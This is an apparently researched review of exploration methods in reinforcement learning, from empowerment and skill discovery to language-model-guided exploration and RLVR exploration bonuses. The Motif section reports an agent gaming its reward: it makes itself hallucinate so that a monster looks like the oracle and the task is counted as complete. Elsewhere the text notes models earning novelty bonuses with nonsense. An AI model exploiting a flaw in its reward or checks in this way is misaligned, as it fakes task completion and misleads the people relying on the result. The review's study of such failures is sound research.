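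Empowerment can also keep an agent in one place. Belikov describes an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because its results are varied and predictable. He argues that changing the reward alone probably can't solve this, and proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy. An agent that runs low would lose some of its control, so it would have a reason to leave the switch and recharge.

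### Skills that an observer can tell apart

A method called DIAYN applies mutual information to whole skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, give the policy an extra input z, the number of a skill. The agent draws z at random before each episode and keeps it until the end. It should be possible to work out z from the states the agent visits, so the aim is to maximise

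I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

The true probability p(z|s) is unknown, so DIAYN trains a network called the discriminator to estimate it as q(z|s). Replacing p(z|s) with q(z|s) lowers the average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is never negative. Therefore

I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

and the agent can raise this lower bound by using the quantity inside the brackets as its reward:

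r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, −log p(z) is 3 bits. If the discriminator does no better than chance, q is 1/8 and the reward is 0. The reward rises to 2 bits when the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 1/2, and to 3 bits when that probability is 1. As the skills become easier to tell apart, the discriminator becomes more accurate and the policy earns more reward. DIAYN also rewards random actions, with a small weight.

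Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds and to do flips. A one-legged robot learned to hop, and a four-legged one learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then took each robot's best skill for a standard task and trained it further with the task reward. On all three robots, this learned the task faster than training a new policy from scratch. They didn't count the earlier training without reward in this comparison, which makes sense if rewards are hard to obtain or many tasks share the same skills.

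DIAYN samples every skill with equal probability. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned these probabilities along with the skills. It sampled the most distinctive skills more often, so the others got less training, and it soon used only a handful.

A serious weakness of the reward is that it depends on whether the discriminator can tell skills apart, not on how different they are. For example, a robot could learn two skills that both consist of standing still, one with its knee bent at 10° and the other at 11°. If the discriminator can detect the angle, both skills earn the maximum of 1 bit at every step. Running to opposite ends of a field would earn no more and would be harder to learn.

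Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and reward random actions to counter it. If the robot's movements are noisy, small differences between skills become hard to detect, so the skills have to move further apart. They prove that on a grid, the ideal solution divides all the states evenly among the skills. But the noise pushes skills apart only until the discriminator can distinguish them. When Klissarov and Machado gave DIAYN as much practice without reward as their own method, DIAYN did not improve on random exploration in their grid and maze tasks. Even ideal DIAYN skills may gather too little information. In a small example by Viteri and colleagues, they looked up an unknown fact at most half the time.

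### Making distance count

METRA, which Seohong Park, Oleh Rybkin and Sergey Levine introduced in 2023, changes the reward so that distance matters. It trains a network φ that gives every state a position in a space with a few dimensions, and it makes each skill z a direction in that space. The reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

subject to the constraint that states one step apart have positions at most 1 apart:

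‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

The constraint ensures that two states are no further apart in the space than the number of steps between them. Without it, the network could raise the reward for any small movement by stretching the space. The rewards over an episode add up to (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z, because the positions in between cancel. If z has length 1, a robot that bends its knee in three steps and then stands still can earn at most 3, while a robot that runs somewhere 200 steps away can earn up to 200.

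This reward has the same form as the eigenoption reward, which is also given for progress along a slowly changing feature of the environment. In METRA, however, the agent can combine the dimensions into skills for any direction.

Park and colleagues tested METRA on simulated robots and a kitchen. It was the first method without task rewards to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone. Earlier skill methods, including DIAYN, mostly failed to cover much ground with these two robots. However, METRA's constraint doesn't separate useful distances from useless ones. A dial setting and a location count as equally far away if each takes 200 steps to reach.

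Park and colleagues argued for replacing mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account. In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2025), Chongyi Zheng and colleagues replied that mutual information could still explain most of METRA's success. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features, performed about as well as METRA. Both methods reward movement through a learned space, so the disagreement is about why METRA works.

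### Covering states evenly

An agent can also aim for even coverage without learning separate skills. In 2019, Elad Hazan and colleagues proposed maximising the entropy of the states the agent visits, the quantity the Crafter study measured in its players. This objective overlaps with DIAYN's, because I(S; Z) also equals H(S) − H(S | Z). Both reward wide coverage overall, but DIAYN's also rewards each skill for keeping to its own small set of states.

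When an agent maximizes the entropy of the states it visits, the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there, so a fixed reward for each state doesn't work. Hazan and colleagues instead build up a mixture of policies. They measure d(s), the share of time the current mixture spends in state s, train a new policy with a reward of −log d(s), add it to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat. A state that takes up half the agent's time gives a reward of 1 bit, while one that takes up 1% gives 6.6 bits. They prove that the mixture gets close to the maximum entropy after a limited number of rounds, if the agent can estimate d(s) and train each policy well enough.

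For images, d(s) is too hard to estimate directly, so APT, the entropy method in the Crafter study, rewards a state for being far from its nearest neighbours among recent states, as measured by learned features. The method depends heavily on those features, because images of random noise can also be far apart. Even exact coverage may not give the agent useful information. Viteri and colleagues built a three-state task where every policy that maximises a discounted version of this entropy stays in a state chosen at random and learns nothing.

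Coverage is useful in theory because, in a small MDP, enough reward-free exploration lets an agent plan for any reward it receives later. Researchers have to test whether this exploration also helps with a robot or a game.

### What practice without reward buys

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), from 2021, measures how quickly an agent learns a task after practising without a task reward. Each agent trains in a simulated body for up to two million steps with only its intrinsic reward, then for 100,000 steps with the task reward. The benchmark has 12 tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. All the methods use the same underlying learning algorithm, so comparing them is fairer than comparing published scores.

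URLB compared rewards for prediction error or disagreement, such as ICM and RND, with rewards for entropy, such as APT, and rewards for distinct skills, such as DIAYN. Practice helped, but no method solved the benchmark, and the skill methods generally did worst. Contrastive intrinsic control (CIC), a 2022 skill method that adds an entropy reward, did much better on these tasks. But Klissarov and Machado found that CIC did not consistently earn reward on the 3-D navigation tasks where DCEO did.

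The data from exploration can be useful even if the policy is not. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Denis Yarats and colleagues let agents explore without task rewards and stored every step. The researchers then chose a task, calculated its reward for each step, and trained a new policy on this data without further interaction. In this project, called ExORL, they found that an ordinary learning algorithm could match or beat algorithms designed for learning from fixed data.

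Those special algorithms mostly guard against overestimating the value of actions that are missing from the data. If the data contain no examples of a robot leaning far forward, a network may wrongly predict that leaning is excellent, and the agent never gets to test that prediction. Varied data cover more actions, so the agent needs less protection. The result also supports the conclusion of Nachum and colleagues that good experience can matter more than the structure of the agent that learns from it.

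By 2025, practice without task rewards could produce policies that needed no further training for some new tasks. Meta Motivo, a model from Meta for controlling a simulated human body, can imitate a movement, reach a pose or pursue a new reward function as soon as a user specifies it. Its training also used a large set of motion-capture recordings to steer it towards the small part of possible movements that people use, so it did not discover human movement from an intrinsic reward alone.

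## Can language models tell an agent what is worth exploring?

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for a new pattern of dust on the floor just as it does for a new door. Filtering out noise doesn't solve this problem. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Every arrangement is new and learnable, so even a reward for learning progress could keep the agent doing this forever.

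People explore selectively because they already know that keys open doors and that snakes may be dangerous. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have learned much of this knowledge from human writing. Researchers have used them to suggest goals, judge events, select tasks and choose places to return to.

### Suggesting goals

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). At each step it does the following:

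1. A captioning program describes the agent's surroundings in words.
2. A language model reads the description and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree.
3. The agent acts, and the program describes what happened.
4. A second language model turns this description and each goal into vectors. If the cosine of the angle between the description and the closest goal is above a threshold, the agent receives that cosine as its reward.

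Each goal earns a reward only once per episode.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM on Crafter without any task reward, after adding many useless actions such as eating a zombie. The ELLM agent unlocked about six achievements per episode. An agent rewarded for the game's true goals unlocked nine, while RND and APT agents unlocked fewer than three. An agent rewarded for every new combination of verb and object, sensible or not, also unlocked fewer than three. The improvement therefore came mainly from the language model's common sense rather than from describing novelty in words.

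The advice was often wrong. About 65% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable, 16% made no sense, and 14% did not fit the situation. Among the goals the agent was rewarded for, only 1% did not fit the situation, probably because the agent could rarely carry out such goals. But the share that made no sense doubled to 32%, because the game allowed the agent to attempt them.

Omissions can do more harm than bad suggestions. The model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which a Crafter player needs for mining stone, so the agent got no reward for learning this step. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty bonus such as RND to cover such gaps. In a second test, a simulated robot tidying rooms did much better in the two rooms where the model recognised over 85% of the correct places for objects than in the two where the model recognised 50% and 67%.

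### Judging events

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked a language model only to compare events. NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from an agent that was learning to maximise the game score, and had Llama 2, a model from Meta, pick the better message in each pair or decline to choose. They then trained a small network to give each message a reward r that fits these choices:

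P(a is better than b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If two messages' rewards differ by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the language model picks the one with the higher reward. If they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. During play, the agent receives r / N^β for a message with reward r that it has seen N times in the episode, and nothing if r is below a threshold. The language model makes all its comparisons before the agent starts training, so Motif doesn't need to query it repeatedly, as ELLM does.

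An agent trained only on this intrinsic reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards did better than either alone. The prompt mentioned scoring points, killing monsters, collecting gold and descending, so the intrinsic reward was not fully independent of the score. A prompt without these hints worked well, but not as well. On two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, Motif made progress while RND never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, RND ended with a higher success rate than Motif.

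Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to rewarding actions that are likely to lead to discoveries. Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens a door, whereas a novelty bonus rewards it for seeing the room behind the door, so the agent must work out that opening the door led to the reward.

In one task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never went below the first level. The agent had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the oracle, and the software counted the task as complete.

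An agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover this trick. With the intrinsic reward, the agent learned to survive and fight, and those skills let it exploit a flaw in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to bad behaviour together. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to descend and find the real oracle. A small change in wording can have a large effect that is hard to predict.

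### Choosing tasks and places to return to

OMNI uses a language model to select practice tasks. OMNI measures learning progress, the difference between the agent's recent success rate on a task and a slower-moving average. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model predicts which others people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of tasks predicted to be boring by 0.001.

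In the Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the interesting and boring tasks showed equal learning progress and the hard ones showed none, an agent whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting tasks. With perfect judgements from the language model, that share would rise above 99%. OMNI outperformed both random task selection and learning progress alone in Crafter and two other environments. But the researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks counted as interesting, so this test measures whether the model's judgement matches theirs.

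A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model write new tasks as code. A model then compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interesting. This check helps because the whole archive doesn't fit into the prompt that generates tasks, and because judging an idea is often easier than producing a good one.

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaces the handmade rules of Go-Explore with queries to GPT-4. The model chooses the most promising state in the archive, picks actions to try from there, and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to save. The prompt lists the actions already tried from the chosen state.

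One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations each, and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another. GPT-4 agents without an archive did worse than depth-first search. They used the same model as Intelligent Go-Explore, so the model's judgement was not enough without a way to return to earlier states. The method must be able to restore those states, as the original Go-Explore did with saved games.

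Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models were good at suggesting candidates when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions. The models did worse than simple linear regression at picking the best action from past data.

Evidence for adding a model's advice to a novelty bonus is weaker. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) had a model rate from 0 to 10 how much each new state helped an agent reach a goal behind a locked door. They report that combining this rating with a novelty bonus worked better than either alone. But they tested the bonus alone and the combination in only three runs each, and one run of each largely failed. The best run used the novelty bonus alone.

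### Language models as explorers

A language model can also choose every action itself. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested this on increasingly complex tasks, starting with bandits. Models told only to maximise reward often settled early on a poor machine. They did better when told to find out which machine was best. With that instruction, GPT-4 nearly matched UCB and Thompson sampling when the machines' success rates differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2.

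In a 5 × 5 grid, the models easily reached a reward at a known position. When the reward was hidden in a random square, they kept returning to squares they had already searched. Telling them to use their record of visited squares reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

Sasso and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the seven hard Atari games with sparse rewards from screen images. It scored 21 on Freeway and 500 on Gravitar, compared with 8 and 64 for a Rainbow agent after 250,000 steps of training. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0. It identified the key as its goal but could not time the moves to reach it, which the researchers call a "knowing–doing gap". On Venture, it did not recognise which object it controlled. They also found that letting a model guide a PPO agent early in training sped up learning, though in an environment chosen to suit the method. The Atari scores no longer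 reflect what models can do, since GPT-6 Astra has reportedly played through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge.

### Separating exploration from exploitation

A low score may mean that an agent never found the reward or that it found the reward and failed to use it. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate these losses by computing the best return that a perfect planner could get from what the agent has seen so far:

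- exploration gap = best possible return − planner's return
- exploitation gap = planner's return − agent's return

Suppose the best possible return is 20, the planner could get 14, and the agent gets 10. The agent then loses 6 because of what it has not discovered and 4 because it does not fully use what it knows.

Grams and colleagues told models to explore grids of rooms that contained balls of different values. The table gives the gaps in the last episode, as shares of the best possible return, and the share of the grid visited:

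| Agent | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Grid visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Random walk | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more reward than o1-mini but explored far less, which the score alone would not show. Of the eleven models, only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro had clearly smaller exploration gaps than the random walk. The models tended to return to places where they had found high rewards early on.

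The planner needs full knowledge of the environment to compute the best return. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies individual moves. Its agents search a grid for the locations of subtasks, which they must complete in the right order. If no known subtask is ready, the agent has to explore, so a move that brings it no closer to any unvisited cell counts as an exploration error. If the final goal is ready, a move away from it is an exploitation error. The measure also penalises going around in circles.

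Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained about 95% of the variation in success, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate explained less than 1%. This does not prove that better exploration caused the success, since a more capable model may do better at everything. The task also can't be finished without finding the right places.

Park and colleagues found stronger evidence about one cause by giving two models an automatically updated list of visited cells, unvisited cells and subtasks. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Both models had already received all this information without the list, so keeping track of it was much of their difficulty.

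Prior knowledge had less consistent effects. The grids used meaningless symbols so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. When the researchers turned the subtasks into steps for cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors.

Poor memory also hurts performance in longer games. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. Without hints, the best model completed 31.2% of the milestones on average. As their histories grew, models went in circles and falsely remembered picking things up. Most struggled to climb back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up it.

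Models can also stop exploring too soon. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point of an unknown function often used most of their attempts around the first peak they found. Simple programs that explored first and exploited later consistently did better. Training models to explore may help. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that models trained to explore a simulated household handled changes to it much better than models trained only on tasks.

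### Games without instructions

The clearest sign of recent progress is GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version with six games of 8 to 10 levels, where each level adds new mechanics. Scores in the full version depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

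Astra's 99.9% in September came from a provider setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup. The difference comes from what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it may have to work out a rule again if it didn't write it down. The provider setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

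Figures from ARC Prize support this explanation. On the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. On the provider setup, where the model could keep its earlier reasoning, the same change increased the score only from 98.4% to 98.6%. Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning effort set to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

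Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard setup. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize reports that Astra expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. At least one frontier model can therefore explore unfamiliar games well, but the benchmark also tests planning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from exploration.

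Random outcomes pose a different problem, because one good result may be luck. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose 50 times between two other agents that could help them. They usually committed to one within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and never reconsidered.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models choose simulated laboratory experiments with noisy results. Three retested too much, spending most of their budget on old candidates. A fourth retested too little, relying on single readings when it chose from an artificial set of candidates. On that set, all five models ended with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy. The models that retested too much lacked ideas for new candidates. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and two of them then made much better choices on real protein data.

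## Do exploration bonuses help when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model can also be the agent in reinforcement learning. Developers mostly do this with maths and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. They call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the problem plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

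A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to learning, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. All eight answers are wrong 92% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in 100 tries, and 99% of the time for one it solves once in 1,000. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, filters problems by how often the model solves them, and according to *ExTra* (2026) it discards the hard ones entirely.

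This resembles the combination lock, except that the model does not start by guessing at random, because its earlier training on text already gives many right answers a reasonable probability. The value of an exploration bonus depends on whether RLVR can find right answers that the model was unlikely to give before.

### Entropy collapse and pass@k

Policy entropy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, measures how varied its choices are. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits. In RLVR, entropy often falls sharply early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Training reinforces the solutions the model already finds most often, so its answers become more alike. More groups of answers are then all right or all wrong, and these groups provide no learning signal.

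DAPO counters this by letting a token's probability rise further in each update. PPO-style training usually stops pushing it up after a 20% increase, so a token at 1% gets no push beyond 1.2%. DAPO raises this limit to 28% but leaves the limit on decreases at 20%.

A model's average score doesn't show whether it has lost rare solutions. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

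pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training it solves the first 90% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### New solutions, or old ones more often?

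Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with few attempts at a problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. This held in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, and does not create new ones.

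Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME, an American school competition that many of these studies use, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' answers to the hardest AIME problems they had solved. They found valid reasoning in the base model's answers to five of six problems and in the trained model's answers to four of six. The programming results are similar, and a guess almost never passes a full set of program tests.

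The changes that training makes can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, which training had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed answers beat the trained model, 67.5% to 61.4%, probably because they kept more of the base model's variety. Making the base model's most likely answers even more likely brought no consistent gain on AIME, so RLVR does more than exaggerate the model's existing preferences.

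Evidence that reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities comes mainly from tasks with several dependent steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search for one fact and use it to find the next, such as a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. The gap widened with more attempts. On maths problems, which the training did not include, both solved 84. The evidence is thin because the trained model solved only five search questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

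*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a larger effect from training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. After training, their models could handle puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. Problems that need a new strategy seem much harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on them stayed near zero in most settings after training.

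A model may know every step of a solution but almost never put the steps together. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore argues that RLVR might still teach a model the combination even if the model has failed 256 times. The experiments suggest that RLVR can combine known skills in new ways but rarely produces a new strategy. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what the largest training runs can do.

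### Why counts fail on text

Long answers, like game screens, almost never repeat exactly, but hashing them into short codes can group too many of them together. *CDE* tried SimHash on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and most answers received the same or neighbouring codes. The embeddings did not separate different lines of reasoning well enough for the counts to be useful.

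*CDE* turned instead to the model's own probabilities. Its perplexity bonus for an answer of T tokens is based on

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

If every token had a probability of 90%, B would be 0.11, and at 50% it would be 0.69. Since a model could raise B by writing nonsense, *CDE* caps the bonus:

reward = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the checker's reward, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and ω falls during training. Among right answers, surprising ones get a larger bonus. If wrong answers score −1, a confident mistake gets a smaller bonus than a less confident one, so training discourages the confident mistake more strongly. An entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because it depends on the whole distribution over next tokens, not on the token the model picked.

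In tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, adding the bonus to GRPO raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. A bonus with constant weight gave no average gain. The best schedule kept the weight high early on and then removed the bonus abruptly.

*CDE* also has a version for PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy. This version gives the value function several heads, as in Bootstrapped DQN, and uses the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. In a linear MDP, this approximates the elliptical bonus. Sixteen heads raised the average score from 46.5% to 48.6% and four heads did about as well, but two heads made almost no difference. These are modest gains on small tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a rise of 2.5 points there means less than one extra problem solved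 per attempt at the whole set.

### Rewarding unusual hidden states

A language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token, may distinguish lines of reasoning better than a separate embedding does. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the last layer's hidden states over an answer to get a vector h, reduce its size with a random projection, and use the elliptical bonus:

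reward = r + β hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

Σ is E3B's matrix C, computed from all the answers in the group instead of the earlier states in an episode. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same vector and the eighth has a perpendicular one of equal length. If the constant on the diagonal is tiny, each of the seven gets a bonus of about β/7 and the eighth gets about β. The matrix is reset with each batch, so the bonus rewards variety within a group, regardless of which answers appeared earlier in training.

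Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with an exploration bonus. On AIME 2024, their model needed 80 attempts to reach the score that ordinary GRPO reached with 256. Across the three benchmarks, it kept or improved the base model's success rate when given many attempts, with some loss when given few. Its answers were less likely under the base model, whereas GRPO's were more likely, so the bonus pushed the model away from its usual solutions.

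The same measure can pick a varied set of answers from a large pool without training. For strong models, this usually reduced the number of checks needed to find a correct answer, especially on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, which suggests that the bonus works only if the hidden states are informative.

### A separate model for exploring

Adding a bonus directly to training can also fail. Zhai and colleagues gave their search agent an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of pages that was new in the current batch. Training with the bonus extended the range of solvable questions less than training without it, though the run with the bonus ended early. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, from October 2026, attributes such failures to using one model for both exploration and optimization. The checker rewards only a narrow set of skills, so it can't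 detect or repair damage that exploration does to the rest of the model.

The method, ExpDis, therefore trains a temporary explorer with the reward

c + λ × novelty × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + length penalty

where c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Novelty is RND's prediction error on hidden states from three layers, averaged over the answer's tokens. The researchers restricted it to right answers because models otherwise earned reward for "novel garbage".

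The next step keeps the shortest right answer to each problem, up to 500 per round, and drops answers that repeat themselves or run too long. A separate student model learns to imitate these answers and then trains with RLVR, without a novelty bonus. ExpDis can run several explorers at once and repeat the whole cycle, starting each round from the latest student. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks:

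| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4% | 73.8% | 61.1% | 79.9% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 81.1% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 82.8% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% | 66.5% | 87.6% |

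Adding the same bonus to DAPO slightly lowered scores and pushed the model below its base version on tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge. ExpDis avoided that drop below the base version. The type of bonus mattered less than where it was applied. With one round on the smaller model, an elliptical bonus gave 48.1% and a bonus for distance from recent answers gave 47.4%.

On AIME 2024, ExpDis scored 52.8% and DAPO 50.1%. Novelty alone doesn't explain this improvement, because ExpDis scored just below DAPO without the filter, or without the student's final RLVR stage.

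Rewarding novelty only in right answers also leaves the original difficulty in place. When every answer to a problem is wrong, none gets a bonus, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. It can benefit only if the variety it learns on easier problems carries over. The bonus of Tuyls and colleagues does distinguish between wrong answers, but when a group has no right answer, the model learns only from novelty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even tiny differences in novelty then have as much effect as large ones.

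### Branching from uncertain points

Go-Explore needed a simulator that could restore saved games, but a language model can return to any point in an answer by rereading the text up to that point. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called FR3E. The model writes an answer, FR3E finds the tokens where the model's entropy was highest, and the model writes several new continuations from each of those points.

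FR3E estimates the value V of each starting point as the share of continuations from it that are correct. It multiplies the advantages at that point by e^−(V − V_previous), where V_previous is the value at the previous branching point. The factor is 0.78 if the success rate rises from 25% to 50% between two points and 1.28 if it falls from 50% to 25%, so the model learns more from places where its reasoning went wrong.

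Qwen2.5-32B scored 40.2% on AIME 2024 when trained with FR3E and 34.1% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. The gain was 2.5 points for the general 7-billion-parameter model and zero for one that specialises in maths. Zheng and colleagues did not match computation between the two methods, so some of the gain may come from FR3E's extra continuations. FR3E doesn't keep a lasting archive as Go-Explore does. It branches at points where the model's uncertainty is high, which may not be the points where a different choice would lead to a right answer.

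### Temperature, more training and easier problems

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. Yue and colleagues raised it until a trained model's entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better, so low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly but did not close the gap. Tuyls and colleagues found that selecting varied answers from a pool sampled at ordinary settings beat random choice at every sampling setting they tried, including high temperature. Selecting for variety stopped helping when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent answers also look novel.

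In the ExpDis experiments, running DAPO for four times as many steps raised scores on both models, while the novelty bonus lowered them. One round of ExpDis scored higher than the longer DAPO run with a quarter as many steps. It is unclear how the other bonuses compare, since Yang and colleagues found no study that tested the main ones on a shared benchmark.

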